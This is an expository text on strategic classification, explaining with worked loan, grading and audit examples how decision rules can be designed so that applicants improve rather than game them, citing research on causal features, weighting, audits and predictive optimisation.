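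Suppose 1,000 applicants have two months of savings. Of these, 600 have two cards and repay at 70 per cent, and 400 have three cards and repay at 78 per cent. If the lender ignores the card count, it refuses all 1,000 because their average repayment rate, 73.2 per cent, is below its threshold of 74. It earns €26 per loan repaid and loses €74 per default, so lending to the 400 applicants with three cards would have earned an average of €4 each, or €1,600 in total. If the lender keeps counting cards, it loses an average of €4 on each of the other 600 applicants who opens a third card to get approved. Dropping the card count is therefore more profitable if more than 400 of them do so.

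Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They consider features that share a hidden cause with the target, such as cards, where the hidden cause is steady income. (Effect features, such as published projects, pose a similar choice when people can change them directly.) Leaving such features out loses information, but no more than there was to learn about the hidden cause. Keeping them in risks unlimited error, because people can change them by any amount. The measure of error used here has no upper limit for confident mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that every decision will be wrong. The result also assumes that the hidden cause doesn't affect the causal features, which is doubtful for the loan, since people with steady incomes probably save more too.

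Under stronger assumptions, a rule that uses only causal features can get every decision right. Suppose people with steady incomes repay if they have at least two months of savings, and everyone else repays only if they have at least five. The lender can't see whose income is steady, so it requires five months from everybody. If everyone with at least two months is willing to save up to five, everyone the lender approves will repay, and everyone it refuses would have defaulted.

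This result looks less attractive to an applicant with a steady income and two months of savings. They were already a good risk, but they have to save another three months of living costs, or €4,500, before the lender will accept them as one. If they can save only one more month's costs, the lender still makes a mistake by rejecting them.

Góis and colleagues also ask when applicants benefit from a lender that anticipates their responses. If applicants care only about getting approved, they lose on average, because the new rule approves fewer of them. They can gain if a loan they can't repay also hurts them later. The condition is

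harm from a wrong approval > (extra costs + value of lost approvals) / (people who now improve instead of gaming + people spared a wrong approval)

Suppose approval is worth €3,000 to an applicant. Of 100 applicants, 40 now improve instead of gaming, ten no longer get loans they couldn't repay, and five good borrowers lose their loans. Together the applicants spend an extra €24,000. The right-hand side is (24,000 + 15 × 3,000) / 50 = €1,380. A default could quite plausibly cost the borrower more than that, so the applicants as a whole could well be better off. The five good borrowers are worse off, which an average would not show. This result is supported by proofs and simulations, but only some of the simulations used real data for the observed features.

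### Choosing weights that reward effort

Sometimes an organisation can keep a feature that people game and still get them to improve, by combining it with another. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A student with limited time can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of each has these effects on their marks:

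| One hour spent on | Test | Homework | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

Cheating beats studying on either piece of work alone, but studying is better when both count equally because it raises both marks. With these figures, studying is better whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

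The teacher can find such weights only if the student can't swap studying for something cheaper. Here that requires

(test marks from studying / test marks from cheating) + (homework marks from studying / homework marks from copying) ≥ 1

The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so suitable weights exist. If an hour of studying added only one mark to each piece of work, the sum would be 2/3. The student could then get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare, and no choice of weights would make them study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. They also show that if some rule that rewards higher marks can induce a given kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

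An employer who judges applicants by their portfolios of published projects could use this by adding a supervised exercise. Training helps an applicant with both, while buying projects helps only with the portfolio. Similarly, a restaurant on a review site can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both.

Reweighting can't make the number of credit cards a useful feature. Gaining a point of score through savings costs the applicant €300, and a card costs €50, so saving would be the cheaper option only if a card added less than one sixth of a point. With a weight that small, the lender might as well drop the feature.

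The method requires the decision-maker to know how much each kind of effort achieves, which varies between people. A student who learns slowly may still find it best to cheat under weights that make everyone else study. Weights can also discourage people from using things they need. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's warning about a child-welfare risk score that counts a family's use of public services. Families might avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of being labelled high-risk.

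### Rewarding improvement that lasts

A single test favours whichever way of passing takes the least effort on the day. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) instead models a series of tests at different levels, much as a lender might offer small loans first and larger ones later. People who pass move up a level, people who do badly move down, and people in between stay where they are. People keep part of their skill from one round to the next, but they have to repeat any gaming every time.

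Call the share of skill that survives until the next round *retention*, and the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one *patience*. No ladder can get people to improve if

(1 − patience × retention) × cost of improving > cost of gaming

Suppose people keep 0.8 of their skill from one round to the next and value €1 in the next round at €0.80 today. A point of skill costs €800 and a point of gaming costs €400. Someone who buys a point of skill now saves €640 in the next round, which is worth €512 today. The net cost of the point is therefore €288, so improvement can be the better choice even though its initial price is twice as high. If a point of skill costs €1,500, its net cost is €540, which is more than the €400 cost of gaming, and people will always prefer to game.

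Besides meeting the condition, the designer has to set the levels the right distance apart. Huang and colleagues simulated what happens when the designer misjudges people, drawing starting points from real credit scores and choosing all the other numbers themselves. Overestimating retention by 10 per cent reduced the designer's benefit by 82 per cent, and everyone ended up gaming. Underestimating retention by 30 per cent reduced the benefit by only 0.2 per cent. Overestimating patience by 10 per cent reduced the benefit by 33 per cent. A designer who isn't sure should assume that people forget quickly and don't plan far ahead.

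This result depends heavily on the assumption that gaming doesn't last, but some gaming does, such as a third credit card that stays on a person's file. If gaming lasted as long as skill does, its real cost in the example would fall from €400 to €144, and gaming would again be the better option. Ladders therefore suit measures that people have to earn afresh each time, such as supervised exams.

### Checking claims and paying for real change

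Applicants may also simply lie about their savings. Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, study lenders that check some applications. Anyone they catch lying loses the loan and pays a fine. If approval is worth the same to everyone, an applicant does better by really changing than by lying when

cost of the real change ≤ chance of a check × (value of approval + fine)

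Suppose a loan is worth €2,000 to an applicant, who can either save another month of living costs, which costs them €1,500, or falsely claim to have done so. If there is a one-in-four chance of a check and the fine is €1,000, the expected loss from lying is 0.25 × (€2,000 + €1,000) = €750, so lying pays better. A fine of €4,000 raises the expected loss to €1,500, which is just enough to make saving worthwhile.

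Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give everyone the rule would approve the same chance of being checked. If the lender concentrated on suspicious claims, liars would make whichever claims it checked least. Fines are most common when the lender does a moderate amount of checking, because many people still lie and get caught. With few checks the lender catches hardly anyone, and with many checks hardly anyone lies.

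It can be worth spending part of the checking budget on making the real change cheaper. Suppose the budget is nine units and spending *b* units on subsidies cuts the cost of the change to 1/(*b* + 1) of what it was. The best split maximises

(budget left for checks) / (share of the cost that remains)

Without subsidies this ratio is 9. Spending four units on subsidies cuts the cost to a fifth and leaves five units for checks, which gives 5 / (1/5) = 25. Subsidies are worthwhile whenever spending some fraction of the budget on them would cut the cost by at least that fraction. Even a purely self-interested lender would then offer them, because people who really improve are good customers. The lender's interests can diverge from the aim of getting as many people as possible to improve when approval is worth more to some applicants than to others.

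Hu and colleagues found that subsidies can also make both groups worse off, with only the decision-maker gaining. In their example, the decision-maker pays 44 per cent of the disadvantaged group's costs but also raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546. If approval is worth 1, someone in that group who starts at 0.35 would pay 0.47 to reach the threshold without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. Some qualified people in the group are no longer approved.

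The two results differ because Hu and colleagues consider subsidies for gaming and let the threshold move, while Estornell and colleagues consider subsidies for real change and hold the rule fixed. An organisation that wants to help should therefore subsidise changes that affect the target and commit to keeping the threshold fixed.

Checks only catch false statements. They would do nothing about the third credit card, which really exists.

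### Keeping faith with people who followed advice

Nearly every repair changes the rule, and some applicants will already be following advice based on the old one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a student who learns how much their average grade must rise to enter a computer science course, spends a year retaking classes, and then finds that the cut-off has risen again.

They suggest that advice should either remain valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date. Anyone who meets the old criteria in time gets the promised decision, even if the rule has become stricter for everyone else. Another option is to apply the milder rule, a principle taken from European criminal law. If the lender lowers its threshold, people with old advice benefit from the change like everyone else. If neither rule is clearly milder, for instance because the lender stops counting cards but asks for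 more savings, applicants should be able to choose between them.

A promise of this kind can cost the lender money. Suppose the lender's costs rise, so that it now earns €22 on each loan repaid and loses €78 on each default. It then needs a 78 per cent chance of repayment to break even. An applicant who saved another month as advised has a 75 per cent chance, so the lender loses an average of €3 on each such loan if it honours the promise. An expiry date limits the total loss. A consultant or coach who can't bind the lender can't make the promise, and should warn clients clearly that the rule may change.

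The notice that gives the expiry date should also offer an appeal with no expiry date, for people whose files were wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also want family members or appointed representatives to be able to act for people who can't easily act for themselves. Their example is a patient on a morphine drip whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

For advice that is too demanding, they propose a limit on how burdensome it can be. Above the limit, the letter would still describe the easiest route but say that it is probably too onerous to pursue. The organisation could then count how often its advice reaches the limit. If this happens often, the rule itself probably needs attention, or the problem goes beyond any one organisation.

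### Giving up individual prediction

A more radical proposal is to stop scoring people on their predicted future. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that such decision rules share flaws that technical adjustments can't generally remove. The training outcome differs from what the organisation cares about, people's futures are hard to predict, and people respond to the rule. Even an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a court might correctly predict who will miss a hearing when a text message or a bus fare would have been enough to get them there. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate, rather than critics having to prove each one harmful.

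The best reply is that the alternatives have flaws too. Colombia's poverty score used a fixed formula rather than machine learning, and officials still appear to have manipulated it on a huge scale. Doctors who could overrule the health score corrected little of its bias. A lottery can't be gamed, but it gives healthy and sick people the same chance of being selected.

Suppose a care programme has 100 places for 1,000 patients, and 50 people in each of two groups are seriously ill. A lottery would reach about five of them in each group. A biased score might reach 35 in the first group and five in the second. The score helps far more sick people in total and leaves the second group no worse off than the lottery would. If it reached only two sick people in the second group, it would still help more people overall but leave that group worse off than the lottery would, and someone would have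 to decide whether this is acceptable.

Neither side is right in general, but the argument suggests a reasonable minimum standard, which is to compare a predictive score with a lottery and with a simple rule based on one or two facts that are hard to fake before using it. The comparison should use a measure of the target that the model wasn't trained on, and it should allow for how people will respond. A score that is only slightly better than the simple rule isn't worth the gaming, audits and explanations that come with it. An organisation can also draw lots only among people near the cut-off, which reduces what anyone can gain from a few extra points.

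### Matching the repair to the problem

| What the audit found | Repair to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts its training outcome well but misses the target | Change the training outcome | Needs a separate measurement of the target |
| Everyone can make the same empty change at about the same cost | Raise the threshold, in steps or part of the way | Good applicants pay for a useless change |
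| One group can change its score much more cheaply | Give the feature less weight or drop it | Less accurate decisions about people who didn't game |
| A feature is informative only until people act on it | Drop it once enough people do | Some good applicants lose their approval |
| Real effort raises several features, and each trick raises only one | Combine the features and balance their weights | Some people may still find the tricks easier |
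| Improvement lasts, and people have to repeat any gaming | Use several levels with growing rewards | Fails badly if people forget faster than expected |
| People make false claims | Check approved applicants at random, with a large enough fine | Many fines if checks are too few to deter lying |
| People would improve but can't afford to | Subsidise the real change and keep the threshold fixed | The subsidy itself |
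| The rule has to change while people are following old advice | Honour the old criteria until a stated date | Some approvals that the new rule would refuse |
| The score barely beats a simple rule or a lottery | Stop predicting individual outcomes | Less help for the people with the greatest need, if the score did find them |
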